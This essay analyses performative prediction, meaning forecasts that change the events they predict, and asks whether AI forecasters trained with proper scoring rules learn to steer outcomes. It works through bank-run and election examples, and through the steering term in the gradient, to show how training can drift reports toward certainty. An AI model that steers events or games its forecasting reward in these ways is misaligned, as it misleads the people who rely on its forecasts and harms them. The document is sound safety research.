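# Marginal and all-or-nothing influence of forecasts on their outcomes

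## Forecasts that change the event, and why exploration seems to prevent steering

A forecast is *performative* when publishing it changes the probability of the event it describes. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, drivers switch to that road and fill it. If a respected analyst predicts trouble at a bank, depositors may cause it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to "performative utterance", the philosophers' term for speech that does what it states, such as a promise. Economists have argued about such forecasts for about a century. The subject now matters to AI developers too, because they train language models to forecast real events and reward each forecast for its accuracy.

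A model under that kind of training can raise its reward by describing the event well or, if its forecasts have readers, by *steering*, which means giving a forecast that changes the event so that it is easier to predict. People often argue that training will not discover steering because the model would first have to stumble on a rare act that steers. The strength of this argument depends on whether the influence is all-or-nothing or marginal. Under *all-or-nothing influence*, the forecaster has no effect until it takes a particular action that it rarely or never takes. *Marginal influence* means that the event's probability shifts a little whenever the forecast does, even among the forecasts the model already makes.

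### The event and the report

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that economic forecasting was hopeless. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) retells his argument, a forecast with enough authority and reach would set off economic activity that would change the outcome and make the forecast wrong. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered this argument in 1954, and Herbert Simon did so separately the same year.

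A forecaster publishes a *report* p about an event that either happens or does not, such as a run on a certain bank this week. The report is a probability between 0 and 1, or a text containing one. The *response function* f gives the event's true probability, f(p), after the forecaster publishes p. If the report cannot affect the event, because nobody reads it or because the event is an eclipse, f is constant.

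Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a bank run to show what happens when f is not flat. A newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run, and readers consult it when deciding whether to withdraw their money. Most might leave their money in the bank if the AI reports 5 percent, but a report of 70 percent might lead so many to withdraw that the bank fails when it would otherwise have survived the week. The newspaper therefore cannot find out the probability of a run before deciding what to print, because that probability depends on what it prints.

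What the newspaper can do is look for a *fixed point*, a report that is still accurate after it has had its effect:

f(p) = p

Simon's argument that a fixed point exists can be shown on a square, with the reported probability along the bottom, the resulting probability up the side, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve f runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it is continuous, it must touch the diagonal, and the report at that point comes true. If depositors react only above some threshold, f may jump over the diagonal, and then no report comes true. There can also be several fixed points. With the response curve that Oesterheld and colleagues chose for their bank, reports of 10, 60 and 90 percent would each prove accurate.

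### Scores that reward honesty

To train or pay a forecaster on results, someone has to turn each forecast and outcome into a number. Write y = 1 if the event happened and y = 0 if it did not. The *Brier score* is the squared error, here with a minus sign so that higher is better:

S(p, y) = −(p − y)²

The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, which is ln p if the event occurred and ln(1 − p) if it did not. It differs from the Brier score most in how it treats confident mistakes. If a forecaster reports 1 percent and the event happens, the Brier loss is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The logarithmic loss is 4.6, and it grows without limit as the report approaches zero.

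Both are *proper scoring rules*. Suppose the event has probability q whatever the forecaster does, and write S(p, q) for the average score that a report p then earns. A score is proper if

S(q, q) ≥ S(p, q) for every report p

so that no other report beats the honest one on average. It is *strictly* proper if every other report does worse. With q at 0.3, for instance, the honest report averages −0.21 under the Brier score, while reports of 0.1 and 0.5 both average −0.25. Nobody has to know q for this to work, which is why developers like these rules as training rewards: the outcomes alone are enough to pull the reports toward the truth.

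The guarantee assumes that the forecast does not change q. Even then, honest forecasts can earn very different scores. An honest report of 50 percent averages −0.25, while an honest report of 95 percent averages about −0.05. A forecaster that can influence the event therefore gains by making it more predictable. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, an essay on AI systems that only answer questions, raises this worry about a highly trusted system that people ask to predict the stock market.

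### The report that scores best and the report that comes true

Once f is not flat, "the best report" can mean two things. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, separated them in the paper that founded the subject within machine learning, and Oesterheld and colleagues carried the definitions over to probability forecasts. A *performative optimum* is the report with the highest average score when its effect on the event counts:

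S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(r, f(r)) for every report r

A report has *performative stability* if it is the best answer to the very probability that it has produced:

S(p, f(p)) ≥ S(r, f(p)) for every report r

To find the optimal report, a forecaster accounts for the fact that switching from p to r would also change the event's probability to f(r), whereas the test for stability holds that probability at f(p) and checks only whether another report would score better. Under a strictly proper score, the stable reports are exactly the fixed points of f, so a report is stable exactly when it is honest, meaning that it equals the event's probability given that report.

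The report with the best expected score need not be honest. Suppose that when the forecast probability of a run is p, depositors respond so that its actual probability is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. Only a report of 40 percent matches the resulting probability, and it averages −0.24 under the Brier score. A report of zero is false, since the run still happens one time in five, but it scores better, averaging −0.20, because it calms the depositors. Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper score there is some response function with a single fixed point that is not the optimum.

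Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the two ways to get a good score *learning* and *steering*. Learning means predicting well under present conditions, and steering means changing those conditions to make prediction easier.

### How training reweights what the model tries

The exploration argument concerns *policy gradient* training, a common way to train forecasting models. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes several systems that apply it to proper scores such as the Brier score. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, use a version of it on a language model that searches news articles and then reports probabilities. Leaving out the searching, the procedure goes like this:

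1. The model answers the same question several times. Its answers vary, because it draws each word at random from a distribution.
2. Once the outcome is in, the developers score every answer against it.
3. They subtract a baseline from each score, in this case the average score of the group.
4. They adjust the model so that answers above the baseline become more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to the gap.

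Suppose the four reports are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are −0.64, −0.36, −0.25 and −0.09, and the average is −0.335. The report of 0.7 beats the average by 0.245, so it gets the strongest push upward. The report of 0.2 falls short by 0.305, so it gets the strongest push downward. If the event had not happened, the low reports would have gained instead. Over many similar questions, these pushes balance out near the honest probability.

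*Exploration* in this setting is just the spread of answers in step 1. The procedure has no separate stage for finding new behaviour, and it never computes f. It uses only the answers the model happened to give and their scores.

Influence can affect the scores only if a report reaches people before the outcome. Much current training rules this out. Ye and colleagues train on events that have already resolved, which no forecast can change, as does *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026). *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the case that matters here, because its models forecast events due the next day and receive the reward when the event happens. But the system only stores the forecasts in the meantime, which should keep f flat or nearly so. A developer who ran the same daily loop on forecasts that people read would have most of the conditions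 for steering in place.

### The exploration argument

Suppose that depositors do read the newspaper's forecasts. They ignore the usual figures, whether 3 percent or 15, but they would all run on the bank if a forecast included the sentence "withdraw your money today". A specific output that changes the outcome, like this one, is a *lever*. The forecaster has an incentive to use it, because a report of 99 percent with that sentence attached would come true almost every time and earn close to a perfect score, better than any honest forecast of an uncertain week.

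But the model never writes the sentence during training, so no forecast containing it is ever scored, and step 4 cannot make such a forecast more likely. The run is equally likely after every forecast the model does write, so those forecasts differ in score only because they differ in accuracy. The model therefore drifts toward honest reports, just as it would if no forecast could affect the run. The *exploration gate* is the general claim that a learner cannot acquire a behaviour it never tries during training.

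Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a similar argument against the broader worry that AI systems will come to seek reward for its own sake. In Turner's account, reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations, but the learner does not receive a description of everything that would have earned reward. Some theorems guarantee that a learner ends up with the highest-reward behaviour, but Turner objects that their conditions fail in the real world, where no sensible learner tries every action. For example, taking cocaine might be extremely rewarding, yet people who never try it do not become addicts, and nothing in how they learn forces them to try it.

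Two features of forecasting strengthen the argument. First, the alarming sentence improves the score only when it appears with a high number. A model that wrote it by accident next to its usual 5 percent would cause a run and score −0.90, so training would teach it to avoid the sentence. Second, a forecaster's reports tend to cluster around the honest value as training goes on, which makes an accidental high number even less likely.

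Some evidence suggests that this kind of training mostly reinforces what a model already does. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, compared language models before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, sampling up to thousands of answers per question. In six comparisons, at most 2 percent of the questions the trained model solved were ones the untrained model never solved. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, training raised first-try success from 12 to 96 percent, but the untrained model also solved every puzzle when given 2,048 tries. The tasks were mainly mathematics, logic and coding, so the results apply to forecasting only by analogy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the main difficulty with checkable rewards as exploring a huge space of responses where positive signals may be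 rare, which is a general reason to expect such results.

Limited exploration doesn't fully prevent steering, though. One of the trained models solved 48 questions that its untrained counterpart had never solved in the sample, although it also failed 175 that the counterpart had solved. "Never tries" is also shorthand, since a language model gives some probability to every possible text. The argument requires only that a steering forecast be too rare to turn up in the number of samples a developer can afford. It also doesn't account for foresight. A model that has read about bank runs might write the alarming sentence because it has worked out what would follow, and the reward can then reinforce that choice.

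### Present, revealed and pursued

An incentive can exist without a learner acting on it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) defines terms for this distinction. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own data. An incentive for a behaviour is *present* if the behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if that learner would pick up the behaviour at above-chance levels, given enough capacity and training experience, and *hidden* otherwise. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way.

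Their example is a system that recommends content. If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the system would score better by driving away the less predictable ones, so it has an incentive to do that. The incentive may stay hidden from an algorithm that gets no data on how its choices affect who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may not act on it, perhaps because working out which recommendations repel which users is too hard.

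In these terms, the exploration argument is weaker than it sounds. Its proponents accept that the incentive to steer the event is present and predict that the model will not pursue it. This doesn't show that the incentive is hidden, because with enough training the model will sample the rare sentence that changes the event. The model is protected only while such sentences stay rare relative to the amount of training. A method that leaves the forecast's effect on the event out of its updates would hide the incentive properly. More data alone would not reveal it, although Krueger and colleagues found that adding a second, outer layer of training sometimes could.

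The argument so far assumes that the model can influence the event only through some unusual act. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) treats predictions as performative whenever they concern people, and people don't generally need a special sentence before they react. Among a bank's many depositors, a few would probably stay put at a forecast of 10 percent and leave at 11. If so, f slopes gently across all the reports the model already makes. Each time the model samples a 12 instead of a 9, it tries a slightly different amount of influence without having to discover an unusual act. Does the exploration argument still hold if every ordinary report already moves the event a little?

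## Smooth slopes, thresholds, and thresholds that average into slopes

The shape of f around ordinary reports determines whether those reports already affect the event's probability. The *influence slope* at a report p is the derivative f′(p), the change in the event's probability per unit change in the report. With a slope of 0.5, raising the report from 10 to 12 percent makes the event one percentage point more likely.

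Influence is *marginal* if f′(p) differs from zero at the reports the forecaster already makes. It is *all-or-nothing* if the event has the same probability after every output the forecaster gives regularly, and a different probability only after some output the forecaster gives rarely or never. Both definitions depend on the forecaster as well as the audience. If depositors all panic when they read a figure above 70 percent, a forecaster whose reports always stay between 5 and 15 percent has all-or-nothing influence over them. A forecaster whose reports on a shaky bank vary between 60 and 80 percent does not, because those reports regularly cross the threshold.

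### Words, numbers and what the forecaster already tries

A number in a forecast can have all-or-nothing influence even though it can change by small amounts, and a phrase can have marginal influence even though a forecast either contains it or doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster publishes one forecast for each of many similar banks and always reports a 20 percent chance of a run. In a fifth of the forecasts, it adds that the central bank stands behind the deposits. This reassures depositors who read it, and the chance of a run at those banks is 10 percent, compared with 30 percent at the others. Under the Brier score, forecasts with the phrase average −0.10 and forecasts without it average −0.22. The overall average, which serves as the baseline, is −0.196. Forecasts with the phrase beat it from the start, so policy-gradient training can reinforce the phrase immediately. Each forecast either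 includes the phrase or doesn't, but how often the phrase appears can change gradually. Each extra percentage point of use lowers the average chance of a run by 0.2 percentage points. This relationship is a slope, so the influence counts as marginal.

Suppose a forecaster can report any number between 0 and 1, but all its reports fall between 0.05 and 0.15. If the audience reacts only to a report of exactly 0.7, the response function is flat over every report the forecaster makes, so the continuous variation in its reports has no effect on the outcome.

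Training can respond to a threshold if the forecaster's current outputs fall on both sides of it often enough for their scores to be compared. Random variation in the reports can also make the average effect of a sharp threshold change gradually, much like a slope. Suppose reports scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.03, and any report above 0.7 adds 0.2 to the event's probability. If the mean is 0.7, half the reports cross the threshold. Raising the mean to 0.71 increases that share to 63 percent and makes the event 2.6 percentage points more likely on average. If the mean is 0.6, only about one report in 2,300 crosses, and training on such rare crossings would be slow. If the mean is 0.4, the threshold is ten standard deviations away, and random variation will not carry a report across it.

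### Many thresholds, one curve

People mostly respond to forecasts with yes-or-no choices, such as whether to withdraw a deposit or whether to vote. A crowd of people with different thresholds can still respond smoothly, so all-or-nothing influence isn't necessarily the normal case.

*A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models such choices in a very large group of people, each of whom has a negligible effect on the total. Each person has a threshold, which is the share of others they must expect to cooperate before they change their own decision. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect everyone else to take it. The number of people who cooperate depends on the mix of the two types and on how thresholds and expectations vary across the group.

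The same reasoning applies to a published forecast. If each depositor leaves once the reported probability passes a personal limit, the share who leave at a reported probability of p is the share whose limits are below p. If the limits are spread between 5 and 90 percent, this share rises gradually as p rises. Trackers tend to make the response slope upward, and hermits downward.

Averaging over people doesn't always produce a smooth slope, because the event may have a threshold of its own. A bank fails when withdrawals exceed the cash it can raise. If 100,000 depositors decide independently, almost the same share will withdraw every time the forecast is 40 percent. That share changes smoothly with the forecast, but the probability of failure jumps from near zero to near one around the point where withdrawals exceed the available cash.

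What smooths the jump is variation in circumstances. Some banks hold more cash than others, and the same bank faces worse rumours in some weeks. Oesterheld and colleagues note that any such factor can be folded into the response function. Write g(p, X) for the event's probability when the report is p and the circumstances are X. If the forecaster is uncertain about X, then

f(p) = E[g(p, X)]

where the expectation runs over the possible circumstances. Each individual g can be a step while their average is a smooth curve.

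A worked example shows how much slope this can create. Let crossing a threshold T add 0.2 to the event's probability, starting from a base rate b. Let T vary from case to case, following a normal distribution with mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.1. Then the response function is the base rate plus 0.2 times the chance that the report exceeds the threshold:

f(p) = b + 0.2 × Pr(T < p)

Its slope is 0.2 times the probability density of T at the report:

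f′(p) = 0.2 × (density of T at p)

At p = 0.6, one standard deviation below the mean, the density is 2.42 and the slope is about 0.48. At p = 0.4, the density is 0.044 and the slope is about 0.009.

| Report p | Chance that p exceeds T | Added to the event's probability | Slope if T varies | Slope if T is always 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.009 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.005 | 0.11 | 0 |
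| 0.6 | 15.9% | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.80 | none: f jumps here |

A forecaster reporting around 0.6 therefore has strong marginal influence, even though the response in each case is a step. Raising the report by one percentage point makes the event about half a percentage point more likely. If T were always exactly 0.7, the slope at 0.6 would be zero.

The example also shows how quickly the slope can approach zero. It is 55 times smaller at 0.4 than at 0.6, and at 0.1, where forecasts about a healthy bank might be, it is about one hundred-millionth. For that forecaster, the influence is in practice all-or-nothing, even though the thresholds vary.

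That last figure depends heavily on the normal distribution's very thin tails. Suppose that in 5 percent of weeks the depositors are unpredictably jumpy, and T is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Those weeks alone contribute 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 to the slope at every report, including 0.1, where the slope was almost zero before. The typical threshold is therefore not enough to tell whether a cautious forecaster has any marginal influence, because a small minority of unusual weeks can decide it.

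### When the averaging fails

The expectation in Oesterheld and colleagues' formula can hide whether a threshold varies between cases or the forecaster is just unsure where it is. They mostly treat f as the beliefs of a knowledgeable forecaster. If such a forecaster knows that a threshold exists but not where, its beliefs form a smooth curve, even if the real threshold is 0.7 in every case. But outcomes in training depend on the real threshold, so a learner whose reports stay near 0.4 will see no difference in their effect on outcomes, however uncertain it is. Averaging produces a slope that training can pick up only if the threshold varies across the training cases. A forecaster that reasons about its audience might still act on the curve it believes in, but through foresight rather than differences in its scores.

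A shared rule can keep the threshold in the same place everywhere. Suppose a regulator freezes withdrawals at any bank whose published probability of failure exceeds 70 percent, and depositors otherwise ignore the figure. The rule applies to every bank every week, so averaging over banks and weeks leaves the step just as sharp. Automated trading rules could also keep the threshold in one place if many firms copied the same cutoff. This influence stays all-or-nothing for a forecaster whose reports remain well below the cutoff.

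Averaging also does little to turn a threshold into a slope if the event responds only to several acts together. Suppose depositors run only if a forecast contains a high number, a statement that a named competing bank is safe, and a call to act today. If each element appears independently in 1 percent of forecasts, all three appear in one forecast in a million. Using one element more often barely changes the average probability of a run, because the other two are nearly always missing. If the full combination adds 0.2 to the probability of a run, raising one element's frequency by a percentage point raises the average probability by only 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in five million. Varied audiences would help only if some of them reacted to part of the combination.

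The exploration argument is strongest in these two situations. It is much weaker when a varied public reads a single number, because the forecaster's usual reports then need only some overlap with the values at which people change their minds.

### What Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon needed

Economists needed smooth responses for a different reason. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a public forecast of prices can have a fixed point, and Simon proved the same for election polls. Both proofs assume that the response function is continuous. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that for a single number, the result is just the intermediate value theorem. The general version uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

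Suppose instead that the central bank lends to any bank whose reported risk of a run exceeds 0.5, so that the probability of a run is 0.6 after reports up to 0.5 and 0.4 after higher reports. Every report up to 0.5 is then too low and every higher report is too high, so the newspaper cannot print an accurate forecast.

Barrow, a critic of Simon's proof, objected in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". The objection has some merit for a forecast of how many people will do something, because a head count can only change by whole people, but in a large electorate the resulting error is tiny. It has less merit for a forecast of an event's probability. A run either happens or doesn't, but its probability can take any value, and averaging over circumstances can make that probability change continuously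 with the reported forecast.

If the central bank's trigger in the lending example varies from case to case around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the probability of a run falls smoothly from about 0.6 to about 0.4 as the report rises. A report of 0.5 is then accurate, so the variation makes an honest forecast possible. But it also gives the honest forecaster fairly strong marginal influence, because the slope at that report is about −0.8.

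A continuous response function doesn't always give the forecaster influence. A constant function gives none, and a curve can be steep at 0.7 but flat at every report anyone makes. The theorem also doesn't show how a forecaster would find the self-consistent report. Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole response function, including how far the public will believe the forecast. A learner that only compares the scores of its own reports can respond to a local slope with far less information.

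### Measured responses to forecasts and polls

Elections offer some of the best measurements of how the public responds to forecasts, because polls come out on known dates and officials count the votes. Some of the measured effects are large but of little use for estimating slopes. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) cites a study of French overseas territories that voted after exit polls had come out on the mainland. The study found that this lowered turnout by 12 percentage points. It compared voters who had nearly conclusive information with voters who did not, so it can't show whether a slightly different poll would have mattered.

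Westwood and colleagues also describe how, on the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight briefly put the Republicans' chance of keeping the House at 60 percent because partial vote counts had biased its estimate. Their odds on the betting market PredictIt rose above 50 percent in the same period, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Traders seem to have followed the forecast, but this too was a single large change.

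*Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to measuring a slope. It uses daily records from Geneva, where about 90 percent of voters post their ballots and officials log each one on the day it arrives. For 52 Swiss voting days, it compares turnout before and after the release of the final national poll, about 11 days before the vote. It defines a poll's closeness as the percentage supporting the trailing side. When that figure was 7.65 points (one standard deviation) higher, turnout rose by about 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. The total was 1.2 points, or roughly 0.16 points of turnout for each point of closeness.

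The timing makes other explanations less likely. Before the polls came out, turnout looked the same whether or not the coming poll would be close. Political advertising increased after close polls, but only on the third day, when the extra ballots were already arriving.

These were ordinary polls differing by ordinary amounts, which is what marginal influence requires, but the study doesn't establish the shape of the response. Bursztyn and colleagues estimated only linear effects because they lacked the statistical power to detect a curve, and a straight line fitted to a step would also have a slope. They measured an average response across the range of polls, and the actual response might be steep in one part of that range and flat in another.

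Westwood and colleagues tested probability forecasts directly, in a game with 1,171 participants and 5,845 rounds of voting. Players started with 15 dollars. In each round they were put on a team, saw a randomly chosen probability that it would win, and could pay 1 dollar to vote for it. They gained 2 dollars if their team won and lost 2 dollars if it didn't. Since winning instead of losing was worth 4 dollars, a player who cared only about money should have voted only when the chance of casting the deciding vote exceeded one in four. This rule has a sharp threshold because it limits voting to a very narrow range around even odds.

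The players did not follow this rule. Their voting declined far more gradually as the forecast moved away from 50 percent. A forecast 20 points from even odds lowered voting by 3.4 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.8 to 5.1, and one 40 points away lowered it by 6.9 percent. Projected vote shares had no detectable effect. The two percentages come from a single fitted line, so they are not separate evidence that the response is linear. Still, the game is a useful example of a real group responding gradually where the theoretical decision rule has a sharp threshold.

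It is much less certain whether the result carries over to real elections. *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (Gelman, 2020) reviews the dispute that followed. Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, found no significant effect of the forecast's format on stated voting intentions among 854 people. Westwood and colleagues had found no clear effect on intentions in their own survey either, but 93 percent of its respondents said they would vote, so there was little room for a difference to show. Gelman thought Urminsky and Shen's estimate was too noisy to count against an effect, but he was also sceptical of large effects from small interventions, and he concluded that he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

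Field experiments disagree as well. Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, gave voters different polls before the 2010 US governors' elections. The polls changed beliefs about how close the race was but did not change turnout, and a much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between perceived closeness and turnout. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that other news may have erased the difference in beliefs between the two groups by the time voters decided whether to vote. Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, did find an effect in seven states. Their telephone messages described a class of contests as decided by either few votes or many, and the version with few votes raised turnout more than a standard reminder did.

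If Bursztyn and colleagues' explanation is right, a widely read forecaster would have a steeper response function than an experimenter sending letters, even with the same voters. One message to one voter may have little effect among many others, while a national poll reaches voters across the country at once and becomes part of the news.

Turnout is also only indirectly related to f, which concerns the probability of the event itself. A forecast that brings out both sides equally changes turnout without changing who wins. In Switzerland, close polls raised turnout more in places that leaned toward the trailing side, and that side's share of the vote rose there too. In Bursztyn and colleagues' simulations, making the polls one standard deviation closer could have reversed several important referendums.

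The closer a race is, the more a shift in votes changes the chance of winning. Suppose a report moves the vote by 0.3 percentage points, and the final result is uncertain with a standard deviation of 3 points. In an even race, this shift changes the probability of winning by about 4 percentage points. For a side expected to get 41 percent of the vote, it adds only about 0.05 percentage points. A forecaster covering many elections would therefore have noticeable marginal influence in the close ones and almost none in the rest.

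## What a smooth influence adds to the gradient, and where it leads

When ordinary forecasts influence the event, changing the report affects the expected score by changing both how well the report fits the event and how predictable the event is. Differentiating the expected score separates these two effects and shows which reports they lead to.

Our example is a forecaster with one adjustable number, its report p on a recurring question, such as whether a shaky bank will suffer a run this week. *Gradient ascent* repeatedly moves p a small step in whichever direction raises the expected score. Some training methods follow the whole gradient and others leave part of it out, but all must estimate it from noisy outcomes. For now, we assume the forecaster follows the whole gradient exactly.

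### The accuracy term and the steering term

The event happens with probability f(p), and the Brier score is then −(1 − p)². Otherwise the score is −p². The expected score is therefore

S(p, f(p)) = −f(p)(1 − p)² − (1 − f(p))p² = f(p)(2p − 1) − p²

and its derivative with respect to p is

2(f(p) − p) + f′(p)(2p − 1)

The *accuracy term*, 2(f(p) − p), pushes the report toward the event's current probability. It is positive when the report is too low, negative when the report is too high, and zero at a fixed point. If nobody reads the forecasts, f′(p) is zero and the accuracy term is the whole gradient.

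The *steering term*, f′(p)(2p − 1), comes from changing the event. It multiplies the influence slope, f′(p), by the forecaster's stake in the outcome, 2p − 1, which is the score it gets if the event happens minus the score it gets if the event doesn't. After a report of 80 percent, for example, the forecaster scores −0.04 if the event happens and −0.64 if it doesn't, so its stake is 0.6.

If f slopes upward, the steering term raises reports above 50 percent and lowers reports below it. If f slopes downward, it does the reverse. In both cases, the steering term pushes the event toward the outcome that the report already favours, because a downward slope reverses both the change in the report and the event's response to that change.

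At an honest report the accuracy term is zero, so only the steering term remains, however small it is. The gradient vanishes there only if the slope is zero or the report is exactly 50 percent. Oesterheld and colleagues proved more generally that if the response function is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability 1, no report strictly between 0 and 1 is both honest and optimal.

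Under all-or-nothing influence, the steering term vanishes at every report the forecaster makes regularly, so the exploration argument is right about that case.

The logarithmic score has the same two terms with different weights:

(f(p) − p) / (p(1 − p)) + f′(p) ln(p / (1 − p))

For a report of 95 percent, the stake is 2.9 under the logarithmic score and 0.9 under the Brier score. The logarithmic score still distorts confident reports less, because its accuracy term grows even faster than the stake. At 95 percent, that term is 21 times the gap between f(p) and p, while under the Brier score it is always twice the gap. Oesterheld and colleagues derived the same split for all differentiable proper scores and any number of outcomes.

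### A gentle slope produces slight overconfidence

If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, the gradient there is zero, which means that

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

The left side is the *misreport*, the amount by which the report exceeds the event's true probability. It equals the influence slope times the report's distance from 50 percent.

Suppose the probability of a run is f(p) = 0.54 + 0.1p if the report is p. The honest report is 60 percent, where the steering term is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Gradient ascent from there stops at 61.25 percent, where the true probability is 60.125 percent.

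The forecaster gains very little from this. The expected Brier score can also be written as

−(p − f(p))² − f(p)(1 − f(p))

where the first part is the cost of misreporting and the second is the cost of the event's unpredictability. Moving from 60 to 61.25 percent makes the event more predictable, which is worth about 0.00025, but the misreport costs about 0.00013. The net gain is 0.000125, on a score of −0.24.

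Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, solved this case in general. In Chan's "drift" model, the event has some original probability, and the forecast pulls it a fraction α of the way toward itself. The model also includes a cost for failing an audit. With that cost set to zero and α below ½, Chan's formula puts the best report farther from 50 percent than the honest report by a factor of

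(1 − α) / (1 − 2α)

unless that would take it past 0 or 100 percent. When α is 0.1, the factor is 1.125. An honest 60 becomes 61.25, an honest 80 becomes 83.75 and an honest 30 becomes 27.5.

A model that forecasts thousands of different events therefore wouldn't need to learn anything about each audience. If all audiences respond with a slope of about 0.1, the model can get nearly all the available gain from a general habit of slight overconfidence. Ordinary variation between the model's answers is enough for training to find this habit.

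The habit is different when people react against forecasts. Chan's "reversion" model covers cases such as an election in which the favourite's supporters stay at home because a forecast makes victory look certain. Extreme forecasts then pull the event back toward even odds. For a candidate whose original chance of winning is 80 percent, the response function is

f(p) = 0.8 − 1.2(p − ½)²

The honest forecast is about 73 percent. The forecast with the best Brier score is about 68 percent, which produces a true chance of 76 percent. Here steering makes the forecaster underconfident, because a lower forecast keeps the favourite's supporters voting, which makes the result more predictable.

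### When the report runs to the edge

Ascent in the first bank example stops after a short distance because the accuracy term catches up with the steering term. Whether this happens depends on the slope of f. If f is a straight line with slope a, then for each unit that the report moves away from the honest value, the accuracy term's pull back grows by 2(1 − a) and the steering term's push grows by 2a. If a is below ½, the pull grows faster, and the two balance unless the report reaches 0 or 1 first. If a is above ½, the push grows faster. The expected score is then convex, meaning that it curves upward, so it is highest at a report of 0 or 1.

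The table follows a forecaster that starts from an honest 60 percent under straight-line responses of different steepness.

| Influence slope | Report where ascent ends | Event's true probability there | Misreport | Gain in expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.6125 | 0.601 | 0.011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | 0.633 | 0.607 | 0.027 | 0.0007 |
| 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.623 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.008 |
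| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.08 |

Doubling the slope from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the event's movement by about five, and doubling it again to 0.4 multiplies the movement by twelve. The report reaches certainty at a slope between 0.4 and 0.5.

In the last row, the response function is f(p) = 0.24 + 0.6p. The gradient is 0.4p − 0.12, which is positive at 0.6 and grows as the report rises. If each update moves the report by a tenth of the gradient, the report reaches 100 percent after 22 updates. No update moves the report by more than three percentage points or the event's probability by more than two. By the end, the forecaster forecasts a run with certainty every week, and a run happens in 84 percent of weeks instead of 60 percent.

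Limited exploration gives no protection here. At the start, the forecaster's reports might vary only between 55 and 65 percent, so it has never tried a report of 100 percent. But the higher reports in that range already score better on average, so training makes them more common. The whole range then shifts upward, until the forecaster regularly gives reports it would never have sampled at first.

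Gradient ascent may still not lead to the best report, depending on where the forecaster starts. The average score is lowest at a report of 30 percent, so a forecaster that starts below 30 percent lowers its report to zero, where the probability of a run is 24 percent. A report of zero earns an average of −0.24, no better than the honest 60 percent, while a report of 100 percent earns −0.16.

When the slope is exactly ½, gradient ascent can move in one direction at a constant speed. In the depositor example, where f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p and a false report of zero calmed the depositors, the gradient is −0.1 at every report. A forecaster that starts from the honest report of 40 percent therefore moves steadily down to zero.

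The choice of score also affects where the report ends up. Under the logarithmic score with a slope of 0.6, gradient ascent from 60 percent stops near 90 percent, short of certainty, because that score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. The true probability of a run at that report is 78 percent, still much higher than under honest forecasts.

Real responses are unlikely to be linear, and a slope that is steep in one place may move a report only part of the way to certainty. For the audience whose threshold varies from case to case around 0.7, a base rate of about 0.57 makes the honest report 60 percent, where the slope is 0.48. Gradient ascent from there passes through the steepest part of the curve and stops near 85 percent, where few thresholds remain to cross. This raises the event's probability from 60 to 75 percent.

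### A bank run with two peaks

Oesterheld and colleagues' bank has a more complicated response function:

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are easy to read off, since f(p) equals p whenever one of the brackets is zero. Putting this function into the expected Brier score gives the gradient

−12p³ + 18.9p² − 6.94p + 0.197

The gradient is zero at two reports between 0 and 1. The expected score has a local maximum at about 0.031 and a local minimum at about 0.516, and it increases from there up to a report of 1.

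A forecaster that starts above 51.6 percent therefore ends at 100 percent, where the true probability of a run is 94.6 percent. One that starts below 51.6 percent ends near 3 percent, where the true probability is about 8 percent. Slightly different historical data could start one forecaster at 50 percent and another at 55 percent, and the first would leave the bank almost safe while the second would leave it almost certain to suffer a run.

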